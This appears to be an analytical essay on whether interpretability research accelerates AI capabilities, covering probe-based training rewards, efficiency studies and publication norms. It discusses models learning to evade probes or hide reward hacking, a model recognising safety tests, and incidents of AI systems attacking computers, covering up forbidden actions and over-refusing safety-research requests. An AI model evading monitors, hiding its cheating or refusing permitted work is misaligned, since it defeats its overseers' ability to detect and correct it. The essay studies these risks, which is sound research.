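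Nanda expects the methods to work best when the training data fit more than one lesson. A model fine-tuned on examples of one narrow fault can learn just that fault, or it can become badly behaved in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Both outcomes fit the examples equally well, so removing a direction for general bad behaviour during training only has to make the broad lesson harder to learn than the narrow one. But if the data require the unwanted concept, the model will learn another way to represent it. McGrath, at Goodfire, reaches the same conclusion and calls the principle "not fighting backprop", after the algorithm that computes gradients.

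Nanda worries more about developers who regularly retrain the probe, for example every 100 steps, to keep up with the model. If the probe is frozen, it may stop working while a new probe trained afterwards still succeeds, but repeated retraining would push the model towards representations that no probe can read. Nanda also guesses that training for pure capabilities does less damage to safety audits than training for safety does. Teaching a model to write code without needless error handling does not push it to hide anything related to deception, whereas training it not to cheat might. He counts preventing cheating as both safety and capabilities work.

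He also questions how much there is to lose, since he thinks nobody has a trustworthy lie detector and Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards is still experimental. That was a fair description of early 2026, but losing the tools would do more harm now. In December, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As written reasoning reveals less, developers have to rely more on reading models' internal activity, so they have more reason to keep those readings reliable.

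Critics in the discussion replied that, in practice, the burden of proof would fall on the wrong side. If a method appeared to stop cheating, they expected companies to adopt it unless someone had already shown that it only hid the cheating. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily test for this, and that breaking one kind of probe might leave other tools intact.

Goodfire's defence builds on that last point. McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, and could include sparse autoencoders. A developer tests a finished model once before release, so the tests can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. He admits that such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. He also thinks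 the two sets can differ only so much, because the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how networks store concepts.

The best evidence on Goodfire's side is that, after training, its reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the new model's activity or the original's. But Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might change this, and hallucination is an easy case, because a model gains nothing by hiding that a date is wrong. Cheating is a harder case, because it earns the model reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting a loophole in its task. Using those probes to penalise cheating during training would push the model much more strongly towards evading them.

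### What frontier developers do

The clearest statement from a leading developer comes from Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Anthropic says there that it does not train against any monitoring of chains of thought (a model's written reasoning) or internal activity, with two exceptions that both involve written reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning had screened some of the training data, and a technical error exposed the reasoning to the software that computes rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

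Anthropic lets its monitors affect training indirectly. When monitoring or an audit uncovers a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it, look for the cause, and train on data from a source separate from both the monitoring and the test. They keep the original monitors out of this process as a final check, much as Amodei described in 2023. In one case, a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff found that an imbalance between datasets had taught it to refuse prompts written in a certain style, and they corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Such repairs make the model more useful. Interpretability can help with the diagnosis, so this indirect route is a more likely source of capabilities spillover at Anthropic than rewards from probes.

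The assessment covers one model, and Anthropic could change its practice for a later one. Nanda thought it unlikely that any frontier developer would adopt these methods soon, because they would complicate training systems that companies have carefully optimised. Others in the discussion disagreed, and one estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that adding a reward from a probe would be only "fairly annoying".

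OpenAI's leaders also discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, so they are better evidence that OpenAI wanted to diagnose its models' behavior than that it planned to train on internals. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who questions superposition.

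### Interpretability's share of the credit

Both methods easily pass the tests of **credit** and **design**, because their results come from the direction or the probe. It is less clear that the credit belongs to mechanistic interpretability. Prasad and colleagues trained probes on Gemma to copy Gemini's labels, which requires only that the information be present. They did not reverse engineer how Gemma stores or checks a fact. Persona vectors also come from comparing average activations, without any account of the circuit that produces a trait.

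Hallucinations did fall, but the gain from the model itself was a modest 10%, and scores on general benchmarks did not improve. The cost saving is larger, but it is measured against the most expensive way of getting the reward. A more informative comparison would be with an ordinary reward model, which is a language model trained to predict the grader's verdict from the text. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one participant noted that such models usually end in a single linear layer, so they amount to a probe on the last layer. If an ordinary reward model trained on Gemini's labels did as well, the internal probes would add only convenience.

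That similarity also weakens the case on **need**, since reward models had guided reinforcement learning for years before anyone called a probe's score a feature reward. Earlier studies had also shown that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answers are true. On **adoption**, Anthropic has ruled out direct training against activity monitors for Mythos Preview, and Goodfire's published result is for a 12-billion-parameter open model.

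## How much AI progress can be traced to interpretability

In 2023, commenters on *Request*, a post by Nate Soares on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether interpretability had ever contributed to a major advance in AI. Soares, who expects that building human-level AI before people understand it would kill everyone, had asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of capabilities. He exempted safety research that raises capabilities as a side effect, and he recommended studying how current systems work, with colleagues who promise not to use what they learn to push the frontier.

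One commenter replied that safety and capabilities research are too entangled to separate. The commenter compared a successful interpretability tool to the debugging tools that computer graphics programmers use, and argued that engineers who could see a model's internal computations would improve it much faster. Another commenter asked for "one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance" that research of this kind had decisively influenced, and said the track record showed almost no effect on capabilities. Someone then named Hyena, whose designers, Poli and colleagues, credit work on induction heads, but wrote only that Hyena might allow much longer texts if it did what its paper promised.

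Hyena doesn't meet the challenge, since it roughly matched ordinary transformers in quality and the hybrid models developers later released use other layers. But the challenge is also hard to meet, because interpretability could make thousands of engineers slightly faster without decisively influencing any single advance. An estimate of its total effect has to include such small contributions too.

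### Citations and a survey

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tried to measure this influence across research on language processing. They started with every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the field's two leading conferences, and added the papers these cite or are cited by, for a network of 185,384 papers. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

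The "interpretability and analysis" category covers any paper that aims to understand more deeply how language systems behave or work internally. This is much broader than mechanistic interpretability and includes, for example, datasets that test models for stereotypes. The results therefore overstate the influence of the mechanistic papers at these conferences.

Researchers often cite interpretability and analysis papers. A random one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, and most citations came from papers outside the category. But researchers cited the influential papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results.

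Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the 50 most-cited papers outside the category, which are mostly well-known datasets, models and methods. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, labels some citations as highly influential. Using these labels, they found that interpretability and analysis had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 papers. They conclude that the most influential work acknowledges such findings but probably isn't driven by them. That seems right, although 22 of 50 is a substantial share. The labels show that a citation mattered to a paper, but not that the researchers would have built something different without it.

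Mosbach and colleagues found more influence on less prominent work. Of 456 papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers, more than a third proposed a new method. The researchers present this as evidence against the claim that such research never improves models. Their examples are methods that build on an analysis of worked examples in prompts and bias-reduction methods that cite stereotype datasets, and neither kind of method requires looking inside a model.

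In the survey, most respondents agreed that progress from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not that it would have been impossible. Half said improving capabilities was one reason the work matters. Respondents rated it least important for engineering large language models, where 31% said it was not important. 72% called it very important for work on bias, and 63% for work on reasoning.

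Respondents who worked on interpretability, or read more of it than of other topics, gave it less credit for progress than the others did. So there is little sign of insiders exaggerating the field's contribution. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or may be judging its average paper while outsiders know only the best ones. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, and 41% were PhD students, so the survey provides little evidence about the engineers who build leading models.

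The citation count's 477 starting papers on interpretability and analysis also come only from ACL and EMNLP. This leaves out mechanistic interpretability work from machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, from LessWrong, and from Anthropic's website, where Anthropic published the induction heads work that H3, Hyena and Mamba credit. The count also ends before developers adopted gated attention and Engram.

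### Testing whether a safety method raises capabilities

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants measurements instead of arguments about influence. Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dan H, he said researchers should measure both a safety property and something that reflects general capability, such as coding, because research that improves safety may improve everything else as well. If the safety property improves and coding does not, that is reasonable evidence that the research favours safety. Hendrycks thought interpretability passed this test, writing that "so far, transparency hasn't affected general capabilities".

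Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, used a related method to examine safety benchmarks. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. They found the weighted combination of these scores that best captures the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.
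3. They ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of four models differ only in that the top two swap places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. A negative ρ means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

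| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9 |
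| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8 |

The capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks track general capability as closely as ordinary capability tests do. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

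None of these benchmarks measures interpretability, and it would be hard to add one that does, because interpretability is something researchers do to a model rather than a skill the model can be scored on. The correlations also describe benchmarks, so they don't show what a particular method does. More capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but a method can still make a model more truthful without making it more capable in general. Prasad and colleagues did roughly this with Gemma.

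Hendrycks's own test, which compares a model before and after a change, suits interpretability better. Most steering results support his view, since steering usually left general ability unchanged or reduced it. But the test detects only changes in the model that researchers modify. When Olsson and colleagues published an explanation of in-context learning, testing their models this way would have revealed no spillover. A few months later, another team used the explanation to design H3. Finding spillovers like that requires tracing where improvements came from.

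### Where the efficiency gains came from

Another approach is to start from the improvements and ask which of them came from interpretability. By an earlier estimate, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 could match an older model's performance with 1/22,000 of the computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which changes were responsible.

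They describe each change by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method uses an amount of computation C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C), so a gain of 2 halves the computation.

The researchers first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing older LSTM networks with transformers, predicts a combined factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured 7.9.

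They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a recurrent network standard before 2017, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amounts of computation that developers used in 2023.

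| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 times |
| Dividing computation between model size and data as Chinchilla's researchers recommended | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. Neither came from mechanistic interpretability. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, four years before Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits, and the Chinchilla researchers did not look inside their models. Even if interpretability were responsible for all the other changes, it would account for only about a 2.6-fold gain. Engineers mostly adopted those changes, which include mixture-of-experts layers and better normalisation and position encoding, because they lowered the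 loss in tests.

These figures are rough. The largest model the researchers trained had 29 million parameters, so the gains at 2023 scale depend on a long extrapolation. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, which leaves some room for unexplained contributions. But they left out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens because the estimates were too uncertain. Together, those might add a factor of 5, which would fill most of the gap.

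The study covers only the computation used in a model's initial training. It leaves out later stages, such as reinforcement learning, and more efficient text generation, where findings about attention sinks and retrieval heads helped most.

The transformer mattered so much because its advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, whereas most other changes gave a small, fixed gain. A large contribution from interpretability would probably follow the same pattern, but the designs it inspired have not shown a growing advantage in quality. Mamba, for instance, only matched a well-tuned transformer.

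In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan pointed out that few advances last, so each case provides little evidence, but a single lasting advance could have a very large effect. A record of small gains is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it would be if all advances were of similar size.

### What leading open models used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models when they came out. The list includes innovations that only inspired a change, as long as the developers cited them, so an interpretability paper could easily qualify.

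None of Barnett's six examples came from reverse engineering a trained network. They are byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens; AdamW, which adjusts weights during training; RMSNorm, which keeps a network's activity in a stable range; ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips; FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention faster; and the transformer itself. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training runs to develop, and many of these nine compute exactly the same result as before with less time or memory. A finding about what a network has learned would be little help in inventing such methods.

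*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives a sense of how much computing time such engineering can save. DeepSeek reported training V3 in 2.788 million GPU hours, while Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on better chips. The paper attributes part of DeepSeek's success to mixture-of-experts layers, a compressed form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two companies' training runs differed in many ways, so the elevenfold difference is not a clean measure of what these methods save. But all three methods reduce memory use or arithmetic, and an engineer can develop them without knowing what circuits a model contains.

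Gated attention and Engram came too late to be included in these catalogues. If someone repeated Barnett's exercise for Qwen3.8 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, interpretability would probably appear among the cited inspirations. It would still be a minor one, because both teams chose their designs mainly by trial and error.

Interpretability researchers have made modest claims. Sharkey and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, write that human understanding of a network's mechanisms is "not necessary for AI capabilities". In January 2025 they judged that the field was still far from making satisfactory progress on most of its goals, which include improving how models train and run.

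### Three biases in the record

Public evidence can overstate or understate interpretability's contribution. One source of overstatement is that researchers credit inspirations they did not need. Citing a well-known finding gives readers a reason to take a new design seriously, even if the team would have tried it anyway. For example, at most a fifth of the H3 hybrid's advantage came from the induction ability that its paper emphasises. If the credit in other papers is as exaggerated, a count of credited inspirations would overstate interpretability's contribution several times over. Barnett also notes that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. DeepSeek, for example, had developed 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for its model. This habit could inflate interpretability's apparent share at any company with its own interpretability team.

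A second bias makes interpretability look less important, because engineers use findings they don't cite. In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, 60% of respondents outside the field said interpretability gave them research ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Only 9 of all 138 respondents said it had no effect on their work. Some ideas become so familiar that people stop crediting their source. Mosbach and colleagues mention two from interpretability research, the "residual stream" and the view of feed-forward layers as a memory.

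Debugging is even harder to trace, because an engineer who notices a fault in a plot of attention patterns will usually report only the repair, if anything. Anthropic's account of repairing a model's excessive refusals appeared in a risk assessment, which no citation count would include. Barnett's method also misses indirect influence, because it considers the paper that introduced an innovation and not the earlier research behind it.

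It is hard to tell how large this second bias is. People who answer a survey about interpretability probably think better of it than people who don't. A shared vocabulary can also make discussions easier without changing what anyone builds. The respondents thought progress would have been slower without the field, which suggests that uncited influence is real but doesn't show whether the delay would have been weeks or years.

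The third bias comes from secrecy. Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, said in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that outsiders don't know how many parameters the leading proprietary models have. Barnett had to exclude those models. Amodei has said that Anthropic might choose not to talk about a capabilities gain from interpretability, so the public record could be missing the cases that matter most.

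Companies keep some capability gains secret, but this doesn't necessarily distort the share that comes from interpretability. Suppose a company makes 100 improvements, 5 of them thanks to interpretability, and publishes a random 20. About one of the 20 will come from interpretability, so the published share is still 5%. The published share is too low only if the company withholds interpretability gains more often than other gains. Anthropic might, since it weighs the capabilities risk of each paper before publishing it. But companies also guard their training recipes closely while their interpretability teams publish regularly, which would make the published share too high.

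Open models give a rough upper limit on how much the leading AI companies could have gained from unpublished interpretability research. In 2025 Gleave described Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models as not quite competitive with the best proprietary models, but far better than the best models of a year or two before. The open models' developers had no direct access to private research at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If those companies had secretly gained a great deal from interpretability, we would expect a wider gap, and their greater computing power already explains some of the existing gap.

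## Would better interpretability speed up capabilities, and should it be published?

The gains so far came from weak tools, so they may be a poor guide to what better tools would do. Some of the people who worry about this also support the research. Nate Soares has written that the field is worth growing and that he doubts it is close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expects that a field good enough to make AI safe would run into serious capabilities improvements on the way. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, doubts that anyone can advance alignment much without advancing capabilities too. Mckernon and Shovelain, whose 2023 post weighs the field's risks and rewards, fear that it could also help AI systems improve themselves. Their concerns add up to an argument with four premises:

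1. People who understand a system can improve it more easily.
2. Interpretability has done little for capabilities so far because its tools are poor.
3. As the tools improve, their usefulness for alignment and for capabilities will rise together.
4. Many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and capabilities are easier to improve, so better tools will speed up capabilities more.

### Understanding and trial and error

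*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways interpretability could raise capabilities. It could yield an improvement directly, prompt someone else to design one, or make it faster to try a change and check whether it worked. For example, someone fine-tuning a model on tax law has to run a long set of test questions after each attempt. If they could see whether a circuit for tax brackets had formed, they could drop a bad attempt within minutes.

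In April 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. They conceded that most advances had come from high-level ideas and trial and error, with little detailed understanding. A commenter on their post argued that this will continue because getting more out of training is hard and many people are trying, so a researcher with a different goal will rarely manage it by accident.

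Others expect hand-built improvements to lose to scale anyway, as the bitter lesson predicts. Potts replies that improvements based on understanding need not be hand-built. His example is how transformers track word order. Early designs gave each position in a text its own code, and enlarging those models would not have let them read very long texts. Researchers studied how the codes failed and found schemes that scaled better. This shows that analysis can help a general method scale, but such analysis counts as interpretability only in Potts's broad sense.

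Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who contributed a signed opinion to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, argues that most techniques that make a network easier to understand also make it perform worse. His examples include splitting a network into modules and forcing information through a narrow bottleneck. The weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI later built fit this pattern. But his argument applies only to models designed to be interpretable. Studying an ordinary model doesn't make it perform worse, and researchers discovered induction heads through that kind of work.

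### What would good tools reveal?

Bushnaq thinks that to align a language model properly, people would probably need to understand such models well enough to write one by hand in C, without numerical optimisation, that is roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. People who could do that could probably also build far better models. Engineers found today's architectures largely by guesswork, and Bushnaq sees little sign that these are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow.

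Hobbhahn and Chan also think that the lack of capabilities gains may only mean that interpretability lags too far behind leading models to be useful. In his contribution to their post, Neel Nanda wrote that the field had done little for capabilities or alignment, mostly because "we aren't very good at it".

This premise is hard to test, because it implies that interpretability will have little effect on capabilities until the tools are good. Since 2023, the tools have improved enough for researchers to extract millions of features from commercial models and trace some of their circuits, but large gains in capabilities have not followed. That is only mild evidence against the premise, because the tools remain far from Bushnaq's standard. Smith, Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, which is one reason DeepMind's team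 stopped pursuing it.

If the largest teams no longer aim to understand whole networks, they are less likely to reach the stage that Bushnaq and Soares worry about. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now favours work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its members investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and ask what the model was "thinking". Knowing why one model misbehaved in one incident is of little use for designing a faster architecture, although it may help correct the training that caused the fault.

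### "One tech tree"

In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Bushnaq argued that research on neural networks is "all one tech tree", a term from strategy games in which each discovery unlocks later ones. He doubts that the theory of neural networks has one branch for building powerful systems and another for directing them, just as physicists could not have divided quantum mechanics into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. He expects people's ability to align a network and their ability to improve it to both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it.

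If q stands for how well people understand networks, the claim is that

benefit to alignment = a · q,  benefit to capabilities = c · q

where a and c are constants. The formula doesn't show whether the research does more good than harm. If a is ten times c, every advance helps alignment ten times as much as capabilities, and the field is a good bet however far it gets. Nanda's position in 2023 was close to this. He expected real understanding to be valuable for both purposes, in a correlated way, but thought it "far better on net than most capabilities work".

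The formula also assumes that both benefits grow smoothly, and Soares's worry is strongest if the benefit to alignment comes late. Suppose researchers can read 90% of a model's features, but the model's plan to deceive them depends on the other 10%, so they audit the model and find nothing wrong. An engineer who understands the same 90% can already look for waste and faults there. In that case, capabilities benefit throughout, while alignment benefits only once understanding is nearly complete.

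The answer depends a lot on whether partial understanding makes AI partly safer. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence that it can. Researchers corrected a misleading safety test by subtracting a vector for the model's awareness of being tested, without understanding most of the model. Smith, Nanda and colleagues report that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%. But the case doesn't show that partial understanding would catch a model that hides its intentions from interpretability tools as well as from safety tests.

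The audit also suggests that some interpretability research has little other use, because a vector for noticing tests does not help a model write better code. Mckernon and Shovelain recommend choosing topics on this basis. They think studying an AI's values is much safer than studying its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. Nanda suggested that researchers ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

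Bushnaq doubts that people can answer such questions in advance. He thinks they would often have to wait years after an insight's publication, until the field had worked out its uses, to learn which purpose it helped more. The induction heads work partly supports him, since another team applied it to new architectures. But that possibility was not hard to foresee, because the work examined one of the most useful abilities a language model has. Bushnaq's objection applies better to general theories, such as a solution to superposition, than to a detector for one kind of misbehaviour.

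### The defender's advantage

A year earlier, Hobbhahn (2022) had made a more optimistic case in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, drawing on biosecurity. Hobbhahn asks whether a technology helps people who protect against harm more than people who cause it. Scientists who make a virus deadlier to study vaccines have certainly created a threat, but may never produce the vaccine. If they do, someone can modify the virus to escape it. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses, or better ventilation, protects people without giving an attacker anything new.

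He argues that interpretability tools are more like the ventilation, for several reasons:

- A developer who discovers that a model is dangerous can act immediately, for example by switching it off. Turning the same discovery into better performance takes further work.
- The tools work on small models as well as large ones, so nobody has to build a more dangerous system to develop them.
- Developers can use them during training, before anyone relies on the model, and can sometimes run only part of it.
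- Ideas carry over between types of network, as circuits did from image networks to language models.
- If people automate the tools, they might be able to check each new model quickly. Hobbhahn was unsure that this would be realistic soon.
- Alignment probably requires understanding, while capabilities do not.

The last reason is the most important. Trial and error is enough to raise a model's performance, but it can't rule out deception, because a deceptive model may also score well on the tests. Such tests can mislead, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

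The claim that safety benefits arrive immediately is weaker. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points out that people can correctly detect misbehaviour without understanding the underlying problem or knowing how to solve it. Switching off a model is simple, but a company that has spent heavily on it will usually want to repair it, and that takes further work, as improving performance does.

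Hobbhahn also allowed for exceptions, possibly including Nanda's analysis of grokking, though he thought Nanda was right to publish it. He saw danger in findings that let people improve a system without showing them why the improvement works. He compared these to scaling laws, which engineers use to build better models although nobody fully understands the laws.

One commenter objected that publishing can remove the advantage. Future models will learn from text on the internet, so a misaligned one might know how a published tool works and how to deceive it. Hobbhahn and Chan later listed a related risk, that companies could train their models against published methods for detecting deception. For a detection tool, the risk that publishing makes it stop working may therefore matter more than capabilities spillover.

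### Headcount as an argument for both sides

Hobbhahn and Chan note that most people who work on machine learning care more about better models than about alignment. Most readers of a widely published finding will therefore be more interested in improving capabilities. Bushnaq adds that directing a powerful AI system is probably harder than building one. If so, a discovery that helps with both would benefit the builders sooner.

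Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that because so few people work on interpretability, a published finding speeds up their field far more than it speeds up capabilities research.

Whether publishing an interpretability finding speeds up interpretability more than capabilities depends on the kind of help it gives. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on interpretability. If a finding saves each field ten researcher-years, it adds 10% to a year's progress in interpretability and only 0.1% in capabilities. If it instead makes everyone in both fields 1% more productive, their relative speed doesn't change, and capabilities gains the equivalent of 100 extra researchers while interpretability gains one. A newly discovered circuit saves a fixed amount of work, but a general account of how transformers compute might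 make everyone more productive. The argument for publishing based on interpretability's smaller headcount is therefore weakest for the most important findings.

Companies' incentives might also favour capabilities. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a LessWrong post, compares interpretability to the space race, which took up to 4.4% of the US federal budget. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, AI companies may fund interpretability because it could show them where their models are inefficient. The post advises researchers to consider who will cite their work, and gives Hyena as a cautionary example.

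The analogy shows a possible motive, but not that companies act on it. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability researchers felt substantial pressure to produce work that would excite colleagues who build models. Another thought the team chose its own directions, though hiring and company culture had some influence. Neither had direct evidence. The team has recently moved towards monitoring and investigating misbehaviour, which would be surprising if it existed mainly to improve architectures. But the move is also consistent with a company needing its products to be reliable as well as safe.

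### Choosing how widely to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing by default. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people who can build on each other's work. Newcomers without connections can't read private documents, and academics need publications for their careers. People also explain and check their findings more carefully when they expect strangers to read them.

They weigh this against the chance that a finding will advance capabilities more than alignment. They recommend "differential publishing", in which researchers share riskier findings with fewer people. The table gives one invented example for each level, following their ranking of risks. Foundational insights rank highest, detection methods lower, and further evidence for known results lowest.

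| Circulation | Main readers | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | A few trusted colleagues who keep it confidential | An explanation of superposition that would let engineers run transformers with a tenth of the computation |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | People who mostly care about AI safety | A way of tracing circuits that might also reveal layers a model could do without |
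| Public preprint | Academics and engineers | A probe that detects when a model gives an answer it represents as false |
| Major conference | The whole machine learning field | A circuit like the one for Dallas and Austin that links countries to their currencies |

Findings can spread beyond the level at which they were shared. Nanda's work on grokking reached a wide academic audience after a thread about it spread on Twitter. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advise caution, since nobody can take a finding back once it is on the internet. They also warn that someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one, because a few findings have most of the impact.

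For the same reason, they tell newcomers not to worry. A first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous, and Nanda adds that such projects rarely produce good research.

Nanda thought that choosing what to research matters more than deciding whether to publish it. If publishing a result would do harm, he thought, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a field that rewards true findings about models and gives no special status to making models better. Casper agreed that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and wrote that anyone who does take it on shouldn't stand to profit from the result. He also doubted that mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of the attention, given that RLHF was already changing the world.

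One participant guessed that norms like these could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, while another thought they would do more harm than good by slowing interpretability. The 10% estimate seems high for norms that cover only interpretability, since the largest efficiency gains of the past decade did not draw on it. It is more plausible for norms that cover all AI research.

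### A closed network and what it would cost

Soares would go further than Hobbhahn and Chan. In his contribution to their post, he wrote that if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. Members would promise not to use the research to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Unlike a private document, the network would be large, so it would keep many of the benefits of open discussion.

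In 2023, researchers at different organisations had almost no secure way to share sensitive findings. Bushnaq suggested that they set up confidentiality agreements early, either as legal contracts or as promises based on honour. If they waited until they had something dangerous to discuss, they would lose time building trust and agreeing on rules.

Secrecy harms a young field more than a mature one, because a young field still depends on recruits and on outsiders who find its mistakes. It also slows the improvement of tools. One commenter on Soares's ideas compared interpretability to cars and to the software libraries engineers use to train networks, which improved through thousands of small changes by their users. The commenter would accept reaching a given level of capabilities six months sooner if, within five years, everyone could easily look inside their models. Secrecy would do less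 harm if the field were waiting for one major insight, which a small group could find and protect.

A mathematics academic in Melbourne argued that many people who could do interpretability research will otherwise publish capabilities research, so recruiting them would be an improvement even if they preferred topics useful for both. A critic answered that seeking prestige from people who work on capabilities is "drinking from a poisoned well", since they will give most credit to whatever helps them go faster. Nanda accepted the risk. He wanted a large field that included people excited about capabilities, and thought "do no harm" was too high a standard for it.

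A closed network also needs members who can keep its findings private. Anthropic, one of the largest publishers of interpretability research, builds leading models and decides case by case what to release. Its researchers could join only if they could withhold what they learned from the colleagues who train Claude. Soares has acknowledged that secrecy hinders research, and that anyone who wants AI insights kept private should start by restricting research aimed directly at capabilities.

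### When AI systems do the research

These debates mostly date from 2023, when the number of people in a field was a fair measure of its effort, which is no longer true at the leading companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) tracks how much of its research AI does and how the company divides its computing power. Yang (2026), a Chinese-language news report for Wallstreetcn, gives the main figures. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. About 30,000 AI agents worked on research and engineering at once, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

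When agents do the work, a field's progress depends mainly on how much computing power it gets. In one week in July, Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing on safety, while safety's share of the AI-driven portion was 12%. So the imbalance in the fourth premise remains, but at this company automation did not make it worse. These figures cover one week at one company and include all safety work, not just interpretability.

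Automation could make a published insight easier to exploit. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI systems as strongest on large software tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. Testing a published idea about architecture is often such a task, because the paper supplies the idea and the training loss measures how well it works. A company that reads about a new circuit could have agents build and test a hundred layers based on it, where a human team might have tried five.

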